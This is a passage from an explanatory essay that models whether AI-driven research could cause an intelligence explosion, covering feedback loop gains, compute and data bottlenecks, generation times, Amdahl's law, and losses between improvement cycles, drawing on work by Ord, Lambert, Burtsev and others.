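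The remaining elasticity is how much research effort rises with capability. There is almost no direct evidence about it, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. A 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, and that gain in capability must increase research effort by more than 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

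A rough comparison uses the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Later, Anthropic employees reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point.

The loop gain is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. By this estimate, AI was contributing a good deal to its own improvement, but not enough to sustain acceleration without more people and chips. The choice of capability index doesn't affect this result, because the index points cancel out.

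The inputs are uncertain enough to put the answer on either side of 1:

| Assumption | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| Productivity rose fourfold over 16 points | 0.56 |
| Productivity rose only twofold | 0.28 |
| The whole fourfold rise came in the last 8 points | 1.13 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |

There are good reasons to think 0.56 is too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also covers only staff productivity, and research depends on chips too. It comes from a survey in the documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it may not match the 16-point interval exactly.

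However, the return may now be higher than the average suggests. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point has been rising. They also cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counted across the whole process of building a model, grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, that would double the return to research. But inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

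The calibration is therefore better evidence about what to measure than about whether AI is above the threshold. The most useful new figure would be how much more research a company gets done with its latest model than with the previous one.

### What the loop does below the threshold

Feedback still speeds up progress when the loop gain is below 1, as long as people and chips keep increasing. Suppose those increases alone would make algorithmic efficiency grow at a steady 1 unit a year. With a loop gain of 0.56, that growth causes another 0.56 units of growth through better AI researchers, which causes a further 0.32, then 0.18, and so on. In total, efficiency grows by about 2.3 units a year.

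The same result follows from a short equation. Let g₀ be the growth rate without feedback and g the growth rate with it. Then g = g₀ + gain × g, so

g = g₀ ÷ (1 − gain)

The multiplier rises steeply near the threshold, from 2.3 at a loop gain of 0.56 to 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9. An increase from 0.56 to 0.8 would more than double the pace of progress. This faster progress would not be self-sustaining, because it would gradually slow down if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. People outside the company might well take it for an intelligence explosion anyway.

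The multiplier compares a world with feedback to one without it. Applying it to the present rate of progress would count some of the feedback twice, because AI already contributes to that rate. The multiplier also describes steady growth after the feedback has had time to build up. How long the build-up takes depends on the generation time, the time needed for one trip round the loop.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

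The simple model leaves out experiments, but a million AI researchers on the same chips might have far more ideas than they could test.

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, extra thought helps less and less, and the supply of chips puts an upper limit on research effort.

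Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what an explosion requires in each case. When σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. When σ is 1, labour's share of the research process reduces λ, which gives Davidson and Houlden's version of the condition. When σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed chips requires ideas to become easier to find as research advances. A fixed team of human researchers could then also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

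They then estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gives a σ of 2.58.

However, frontier models also grew, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments near the size of the frontier model instead of raw computing power, the estimate falls to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

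The data cannot show which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also estimated research computing from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

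Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling on effective research effort may be high. Suppose labour and chips start out equally important, and the number of AI researchers grows without limit while the number of chips stays fixed. Research effort can then at most double if σ is 0.5, but it can rise about fivefold if σ is 0.7 and about 500-fold if σ is 0.9. An Epoch AI article quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that a software-based acceleration would last only until computing power became the limit, and that nobody had a good estimate of how soon that would be.

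AI researchers seem to think computing power is a fairly loose limit on their progress. Those interviewed for another forecast, which Davidson and Houlden cite, guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them by 40%. The slowdown would be 90% if nothing could substitute for experiments. But these guesses are about having fewer chips per person, and they may not hold for a research staff thousands of times larger. AI systems might also become better than people at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones, which would let the same chips support more useful tests.

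Training needs chips as well. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues take this as conclusive evidence against models in which a better algorithm gives the same gain at every scale. In an extreme case, each algorithmic advance would work only in a larger training run than the last, so progress would stop soon after the number of chips stopped growing.

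Cunningham and colleagues also reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but no frontier developer has had to work with a fixed stock.

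### Data, human tasks and large research teams

Training data could also limit the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering text for pretraining seems to bring a one-time gain. Data for post-training may be easier to keep producing, since AI systems can help design the tasks that later models learn from. Other researchers argue that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data. If so, a shortage of data would matter less.

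People may remain a bottleneck if AI can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways for AI to improve. It can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, or more capable, so that fewer tasks require a human. If research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, the human tasks limit its speed however much AI labour is available. Cutting the human share from a tenth to a twentieth then raises the maximum speed-up from ten times to twenty. A calculation based only on how many AI workers a company can run therefore omits much of what determines whether human tasks slow the feedback loop.

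The standard model assumes that each doubling of the research staff speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't hold at every staff size. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. The tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can usefully work at once.

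Trammell calls the means of dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology", which includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

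AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their records. But identical systems also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people would. A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe suggests that this limit can appear quickly. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, and better coordination software might change them.

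### Narrow and broad capabilities

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capabilities count toward the condition for acceleration, so AI research could speed up without AI improving any faster at negotiation or medical diagnosis.

Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if algorithmic gains keep carrying over to them. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 5% less time than the last but adds 10% less to broad capability. AI research would then speed up, while broad capability would grow about 5% more slowly with each doubling. This could happen if more computation were enough to make AI superhuman at optimising code, but other skills required data that nobody had collected.

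Uneven progress within AI research can likewise cause temporary bursts of growth. Agents can quickly and cheaply test changes meant to make a finished model run faster, but testing a new network design may take an expensive training run. As AI makes some parts of research cheap, the other parts come to make up most of the cost, and a loop gain that started above 1 can fall below it.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that narrow progress might turn into broad progress. A system working only to raise a benchmark score might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Either would help with tasks that have little data. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow capabilities than for broad ones.

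## How the length of each cycle limits the speed

The standard growth model assumes that a rise in algorithmic efficiency immediately puts more AI researchers to work on the next improvement. In practice, developers have to test an improvement, build it into a system and often train a new model before it helps with further research. Ord argues that whether growth can become infinite in a finite time depends more on this delay, called the generation time, than on the size of the improvements.

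### Smooth growth and growth in steps

Suppose an index of AI capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square:

dA/dt = A²

The first doubling takes six months, the next takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. A becomes infinite after exactly one year, a point that mathematicians call a singularity. The standard model also has a singularity whenever λ/β is above 1.

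Now suppose the gain is still A² but arrives only once a year, when a new system replaces the old one. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of steps come before that date and each adds a finite amount. The same would be true with a steeper formula or monthly steps.

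A process in steps can reach infinity only if the steps keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition:** T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, so infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition:** ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every finite number.

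The length of each cycle can shrink towards zero without meeting the Zeno condition. If cycles last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the first thousand take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4 years, and the total grows without limit. If the first cycle lasts a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years, so the condition holds.

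We can infer little about speed from the theorem, as two of Ord's examples show if the first cycle lasts a year. In the first example, which has no singularity, the nth cycle lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If A starts at 1, A has more than 600 digits after just over two years. In the second, which has a singularity after about a century, the nth cycle lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. After 50 years, A has risen by only about 69.

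Nobody can tell from measurements whether a singularity lies ahead, because both conditions depend on the whole infinite series. Suppose an index grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, the index would never become infinite, although in the usual economic models growth that accelerates like this always leads to a singularity. The index would still rise about 310-fold in the first year, which is probably what a government would most want to know.

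### Solomonoff's example with a minimum cycle length

Ord illustrates the Zeno condition with a simplified version of a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose the speed of computer chips doubles every two years, and AI systems running on those chips take over the research that speeds them up. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, at which point the chips are infinitely fast.

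Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a slower trend, in which the cost of computing halved every four years. He let c be the size of the computer science community, including AI, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = a × c

Here R is the rate of spending on AI researchers, and a is set to match the four-year trend. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the process less than five times as long.

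Solomonoff thought a hundredfold increase in about 11 years was very likely, though he did not expect an actual infinity. He compared the effect of the increase to getting a century of inventions, from relativity to lasers, in a single year.

Suppose that in the simplified version no cycle can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The next would take about three weeks without the minimum, so it and every later doubling take a month. After four years, when the speed becomes infinite in the original model, the chips are only 64 times as fast as at the start. But doubling every month multiplies the speed by 4,096 a year, so after five years they are about 262,000 times as fast.

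A hard takeoff is therefore still possible even if a singularity is ruled out. If takeoff required a thousandfold improvement, which is about ten doublings, it would take ten months at one doubling a month. If the minimum cycle were a year, with one doubling per cycle, it would take ten years, which is a soft takeoff.

Ord told Wiblin (2026) in an interview that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he warned that progress could be dangerously fast even without accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress.

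### What sets the minimum for each cycle

AI development has several feedback loops, and Ord puts their generation times anywhere from seconds to decades.

The fastest loops change the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but it then needs time to test the new version on enough tasks to see whether it is better. Ord expects the gains from changing the scaffold to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

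Improvements to low-level code have a similar limit. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, achieved a 23% improvement in a program used to train the company's Gemini models, but this cut training time by only about 1%. The program must have taken up roughly a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

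Post-training changes the model's weights and takes longer. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish a task before a verifier can score the result. Suppose one attempt takes ten hours and training needs 100 rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced. The run then takes at least 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, however many chips the developer has. This minimum could rise as developers train AI on longer tasks.

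Pretraining a frontier model took about three months in early 2025. Developers partly choose this length. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models had grown about 40% a year since 2020. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that started later could use better algorithms and chips to overtake.

In a simple version of this trade-off, the longest worthwhile training run is 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithms and chips. Epoch AI's central figures are a threefold improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in chips each year, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median for full automation, the limit would fall to about 40 days. A takeoff would therefore give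 developers a strong reason to shorten their training runs.

More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point. Training processes data in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch, so the next batch can't start until the weights are updated. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it. Additional chips can share the work at each step, but the steps still happen one after another, and moving data within and between chips takes time.

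Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could be on the hardware of the time. Above about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run then completed, chips would spend a growing share of their time waiting for data. Above about 10³¹ operations, the run could not be finished in three months with any number of chips. The limits for a one-month run would be lower. Larger batches, or networks with fewer and wider layers, could raise these limits, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think this may be hard.

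Hardware has the longest cycles. Ord says that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chip makers use to print the finest circuits, takes decades. Even buying more existing chips takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. On the earlier trend, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

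All these loops run at the same time, and the fast ones depend on the slow ones. Once agents have found the best scaffold for a model, they need a better model to make further progress, and eventually the developer needs more chips. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on how much improvement each fast loop can deliver before further progress requires a slower one.

### Whether training time would prevent a fast takeoff

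Developers can use part of each gain in training efficiency to shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of a 30-fold gain. A developer could make the next run three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more capable.

If each run takes a fraction k of the time of the one before, infinitely many runs take 1/(1 − k) times as long in total as the first. With a first run of two months, that is 20 months if k is 0.9 and eight months if k is 0.75. But this requires runs to get arbitrarily short. If k is 0.75 and no run can take less than a week, the first eight runs take about seven months, and the developer completes just under 30 runs in the first year and 52 a year after that. A minimum of one week would still allow a lot of progress, provided that each short run produced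 a better model.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow an acceleration. If software would have to double five times to double the pace of progress without retraining, it has to double six times with retraining, because the developer uses one doubling to halve the training time instead of making models more capable. The acceleration then takes about 20% longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most, since a pace that would otherwise have doubled after one software doubling now doubles after two.

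This estimate assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. The note also includes simulations of a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long. In these simulations, retraining lengthens the time until capability becomes infinite by a factor of two to three and a half:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months if the first run takes 100 days | Months if the first run takes 30 days |
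|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Forethought concludes that a software-driven explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand, or running models more efficiently and post-training bring large gains. The simulated company updates one model continuously, so a company that had to train each model from scratch might progress more slowly. The simulations also have no minimum delay, and Ord's theorem implies that they would never reach infinity if they had one.

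The estimates are rough, but they make a takeoff of minutes or days look very unlikely unless scaffolds and post-training can improve AI far more than Ord expects. A ten-month takeoff remains possible, and it would still count as a hard takeoff.

### Ceilings and the phases of an explosion

Ord lists several ceilings that might stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm. AI systems might also lack the data to learn certain skills, or become too complicated to improve further.

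Ord uses a standard equation for growth that levels off at a ceiling K:

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

If K is a million times the starting level, the ceiling slows growth by only 0.1% when A has grown a thousandfold, and by half about nine doublings later. It is therefore hard to estimate the ceiling from early measurements.

A comparison with the human brain suggests that the efficiency of AI training could double at least six or seven more times. Eth and Davidson estimate that the brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the 30 years it takes to become a productive adult. The largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need about a hundredth of the computation. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before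 birth.

Training data might set a tighter limit on speed. Developers now improve it by paying human experts and by having AI reproduce software that people wrote. Forethought points out in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that these methods stop working above human level, because AI would then need better data than people can provide. Forethought expects AI systems to make this data themselves, so the need for it would slow an explosion but not stop it.

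Growth can also run into a limit on its speed before it reaches a limit on its level. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, and describes an explosion in four phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at its usual rate.
2. AI does more and more of the research. The generation time falls, and growth accelerates.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth stops accelerating but continues exponentially at its new, much higher rate.
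4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Acceleration therefore ends when progress is fastest. In the chip example with a minimum cycle of one month, growth stops accelerating before the end of the fourth year. Nearly all of the improvement comes afterwards, so the end of acceleration is not a sign that the danger has passed.

### Scales of capability and reports of generation time

Unlike time, capability has no natural unit. The same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another, as with chess ratings, so whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale. Ord shows that a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

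Some scales, however, turn ordinary progress into an infinity. A system that fails at one task in ten averages ten tasks per failure, and one that fails at one in a thousand averages a thousand. If the first system stopped failing, this number would become infinite, although its success rate would only have risen from 90% to 100%. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had an infinity at the edge that physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

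METR's time horizon has a similar problem. It measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model that could do every task of the kind METR tests, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. So although a steep rise in time horizons is good evidence that AI can do longer tasks, it is much weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion is near.

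Ord suggests that governments could require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Outsiders can't work these out from release dates, because a company with several overlapping projects can release a model every few weeks even if each project takes half a year. Playtech reported that in September 2026 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind pointed to new Gemini versions only weeks apart as a sign that improvement was getting faster. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credited recursive self-improvement with speeding up development. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he attributed the gains in Gemini 4 largely to investments and decisions made six or seven months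 earlier.

Release dates can also make a cycle look longer than it is. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement, and the developer may already be using the model for research during that time. To report a generation time accurately, a company would have to record when it found an improvement and when it first used a system containing that improvement to look for the next one.

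## How losses between cycles weaken the feedback

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much of each improvement reaches the next system. An AI system may propose a hundred changes to a training method, but its successor benefits only from those that work, pass the tests and fit with the rest of the training run. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that losses and other friction will prevent a fast takeoff, even though AI already helps improve AI.

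### Lambert's argument

Lambert says an explosion requires three things. The loop has to be closed, so that models keep producing better models. It has to amplify itself, so that each model brings a larger improvement than the last. And it has to keep running without losing efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three and that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, though he still expects large and socially destabilising changes within a few years. He also thinks Allen's complexity brake will offset much of what AI gains on individual tasks.

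Lambert's first complaint is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can work on a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but people don't always find a model with a better score more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers have to gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for network designs and settings, but says it never changed his job.

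Some later studies of research agents support him. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that agents sometimes reach competitive solutions, but not consistently, and that they rarely produce genuine innovations. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes two agent systems that together ran more than 220 experiments. One of the systems wasted 18% of its iterations. According to the paper, the most fundamental open problem is that current models don't reliably question whether they are optimising the right metric, so people still have to design the evaluations.

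Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel. Agents built on similar models tend to produce similar solutions, and someone has to find useful work for all of them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40. Few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same problem.

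*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives an example of this duplication. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a software library, in assembly language, and could read one another's notes and results. Within 13 minutes, two of them had separately built the same two features, and the second version of each added nothing to the best score. One agent had announced its plan in the notes, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the right note. Duplication may be worse in larger groups. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that agents' written reasoning overlapped more as their number grew. Groups with varied personas overlapped less and performed better.

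Finally, research leaders decide which projects get computing power, and AI companies need their chips to earn money as well as to run experiments. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly. He thinks it matters more as a reason to worry less about losing control of AI, because a company is unlikely to let an AI system use billions of dollars' worth of chips unsupervised.

### Amdahl's law

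To illustrate the limit on parallel agents, Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that also underlies Thorstad's argument about slow steps. It gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If that part originally took a share p of the time and now runs s times as fast,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90% of the work 20 times as fast. AI's part now takes 4.5 days and the rest still takes 10, so the whole project runs about 6.9 times faster. If AI were 200 times as fast, the project would run about 9.6 times faster, and it could never run more than ten times faster because the rest would still take 10 days.

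By the same law, the feedback weakens as AI gets faster. When AI works at human speed, making it 1% faster speeds up the whole project by 0.9%. At 20 times human speed, another 1% speeds up the project by only 0.3%, and at 200 times by 0.04%. If people keep a fixed share of the work and nothing else changes, the loop gain must eventually fall below 1, however high it started.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people who direct AI agents. In Liang's model, people have to make every decision that an agent can't infer from what it already knows, and check the results. Doubling the size of a project then doubles the human effort it needs, no matter how good the agents are, unless the agents need no help at all.

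But better agents still reduce the effort each decision takes. In one of Liang's simulations, it fell from 1.05 units when agents could infer nothing about what people wanted to 0.06 when they could infer 99% of it. The same people could then direct about 17 times as much work. The simulations only illustrate Liang's assumptions, and Liang says the most likely way for those assumptions to fail is for agents to learn during a task.

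A ceiling can also be high enough to allow a hard takeoff. Forethought calculates that with a fixed stock of chips, and under one plausible assumption about how much this limits research, progress could still become about 30 times as fast as today.

### The transmitted fraction

In the comments on Interconnects, a reader objected that "lossy" was a misnomer, because the essay was mostly about bottlenecks. Lambert answered that he had spent a while looking for something better and that the idea needed a name to catch on. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a model in which loss has an exact meaning. The model measures research capability by how cheaply AI can complete a fixed set of tasks, and describes the loop with four quantities:

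- **Potential gain (a)** is how much a small increase in capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing were lost.
- **Transmitted fraction (χ)** is the share of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the successor.
- **Rising difficulty (σ)** is how quickly research becomes less productive as capability advances.
- **Delay (τ)** is the time before an improvement comes back as greater research capability.

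The loop gain is then

R = χ × a ÷ σ

and the threshold is 1. Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition.

Suppose a/σ is 1.4, so the loop gain would be 1.4 if nothing were lost. An improvement worth 10 units would lead to another worth 14, then 19.6, then 27.4. If only 60% of each gain carries over to the next cycle, the loop gain falls to 0.84, and the same improvement leads to 8.4 units, then 7.1, then 5.9. To keep the loop gain at 1, 1/1.4 of each gain, or about 71%, must carry over. Below that level, progress continues because the successor keeps its predecessor's abilities and loses only part of the new gain, but progress no longer sustains its own acceleration.

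Loss can therefore turn an explosion into a finite speed-up, but that speed-up may be large. The last column of this table applies the multiplier for loops below the threshold, which assumes that staff and chips keep growing:

| Transmitted fraction | Loop gain | Speed compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 0.70 | 3.3 times |
| 60% | 0.84 | 6.3 times |
| 70% | 0.98 | 50 times, after many cycles |
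| 80% | 1.12 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

If staff and chips grow exponentially and the loop gain stays at 0.84, algorithmic efficiency also grows exponentially, and much faster than without feedback. Losses alone therefore don't produce Lambert's straight line. Growth would slow to a straight line only if something else changed, such as outside inputs growing more slowly or the losses getting steadily worse.

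The losses could get worse as the amount of AI research grows. Burtsev notes that reviewers and the chips that run experiments can become overloaded, so the transmitted fraction may depend on how much work the system handles. Lambert similarly claims that more agents bring more loss and repetition.

Several small losses can add up to a large one. If testing, integration and training each pass on 85% of a gain, only 61% gets through all three. If each passes on 90%, 73% gets through, which is just above the break-even point in the example. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports one such loss in a study of one agent that spent several weeks designing neural networks. Results at one model size were a misleading guide to another, which the paper calls "cross-scale anti-transfer". The study covers only one run, but a developer that tests ideas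 on small models to save chips would lose part of its gains this way.

The transmitted fraction can be high without full autonomy. People who approve every change can still pass on most of the gain if they work efficiently, and a fully autonomous system can lose most of it if its results fail their tests. We therefore can't infer much about the size of the loop gain from Lambert's point that people will stay in charge of budgets.

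### Delay, rising difficulty and shared progress

When the loop gain is above 1, how quickly the acceleration appears also depends on the delay in the loop. In Burtsev's model, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of the loop gain R during each delay τ, so its maximum growth rate is ln R/τ. With a loop gain of 1.4 and a delay of six months, the effect can at most double in a year. With a delay of one month, it could grow up to 57-fold. More staff and chips bring growth closer to this limit but can't raise it above the limit.

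Extra staff and chips also don't change the loop gain in the basic model, because faster research makes both the feedback and the harder problems arrive sooner. Rapid progress can therefore happen below the threshold, and a loop that has just crossed it may look like ordinary growth. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic was recently improving its models about twice as fast as before. That speedup alone can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

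Rising difficulty can later bring the loop gain back below 1. Burtsev simulates this with a limit on what the current approach to AI can achieve. The transmitted fraction starts at 50% and rises as AI improves, with a delay of half a year. The table shows how long AI takes to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence, and how much longer it takes to reach superintelligence. The peak loop gains follow from Burtsev's formula.

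| Highest loop gain | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The simulations show that feedback can speed up progress a great deal without an explosion. In the third row, the loop gain barely exceeds 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, but the second interval still shrinks from 72 years to about 12. Even a loop gain that never exceeds 0.18 shortens it by 19 years. The dates themselves mean little, because Burtsev set the 24-year baseline to match surveys of experts, chose the levels of AGI and superintelligence for illustration, and had no direct estimates of the gain or the transmitted fraction.

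A scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration, but Lambert doubts that AI will produce new paradigms. If he is right, AI might quickly exhaust what current methods offer, and progress might then stall until people find better ones. The acceleration before that could still be large enough to count as a hard takeoff.

Burtsev's model also covers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of three laboratories has a loop gain of 0.6 from its own work, and gets another 0.25 from each of the other two. None could sustain an acceleration alone, but if all three improve equally, each gets back 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 times the original improvement. Together they are above the threshold. (For unequal laboratories, the combined loop gain is the largest eigenvalue of the table of transfers between them.)

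Burtsev compares three such arrangements. Closed laboratories that share little take about 6.1 years to go from AGI to superintelligence, even though the leader alone starts exactly at the threshold. An open group takes 2.8 years, although each member starts below the threshold and the group puts in 20% less research effort. Rival blocs with 20% more effort than the closed laboratories reach AGI first but then take about 4.5 years. These figures also depend on assumed values, including a different delay in each case. Even so, the industry may keep a gain that one company loses, since rivals may use ideas that the company failed to use.

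### Whether better models remove the frictions

Another reader asked Lambert whether the friction was structural or "just today's bottleneck". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues for an explosion on the corresponding ground that as AI takes over more tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research. In Amdahl's law, p, the share of the work that is sped up, then rises along with s, the speedup of that share.

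The feedback stays strong only if the human share of the work shrinks quickly. If people do 10% of the work and AI is 20 times as fast, research speeds up 6.9 times. If the human share halves each time AI's speed doubles, the speed-up rises to 13.6 times and then 26.9 times, so the ceiling set by human work barely slows the loop. If AI's speed doubles twice but the human share stays at 10%, the speed-up reaches only 9.0 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that new abilities raise the ceiling without supplying any AI labour. AI also has to become more efficient, so that a company can run enough of it to get near the new ceiling.

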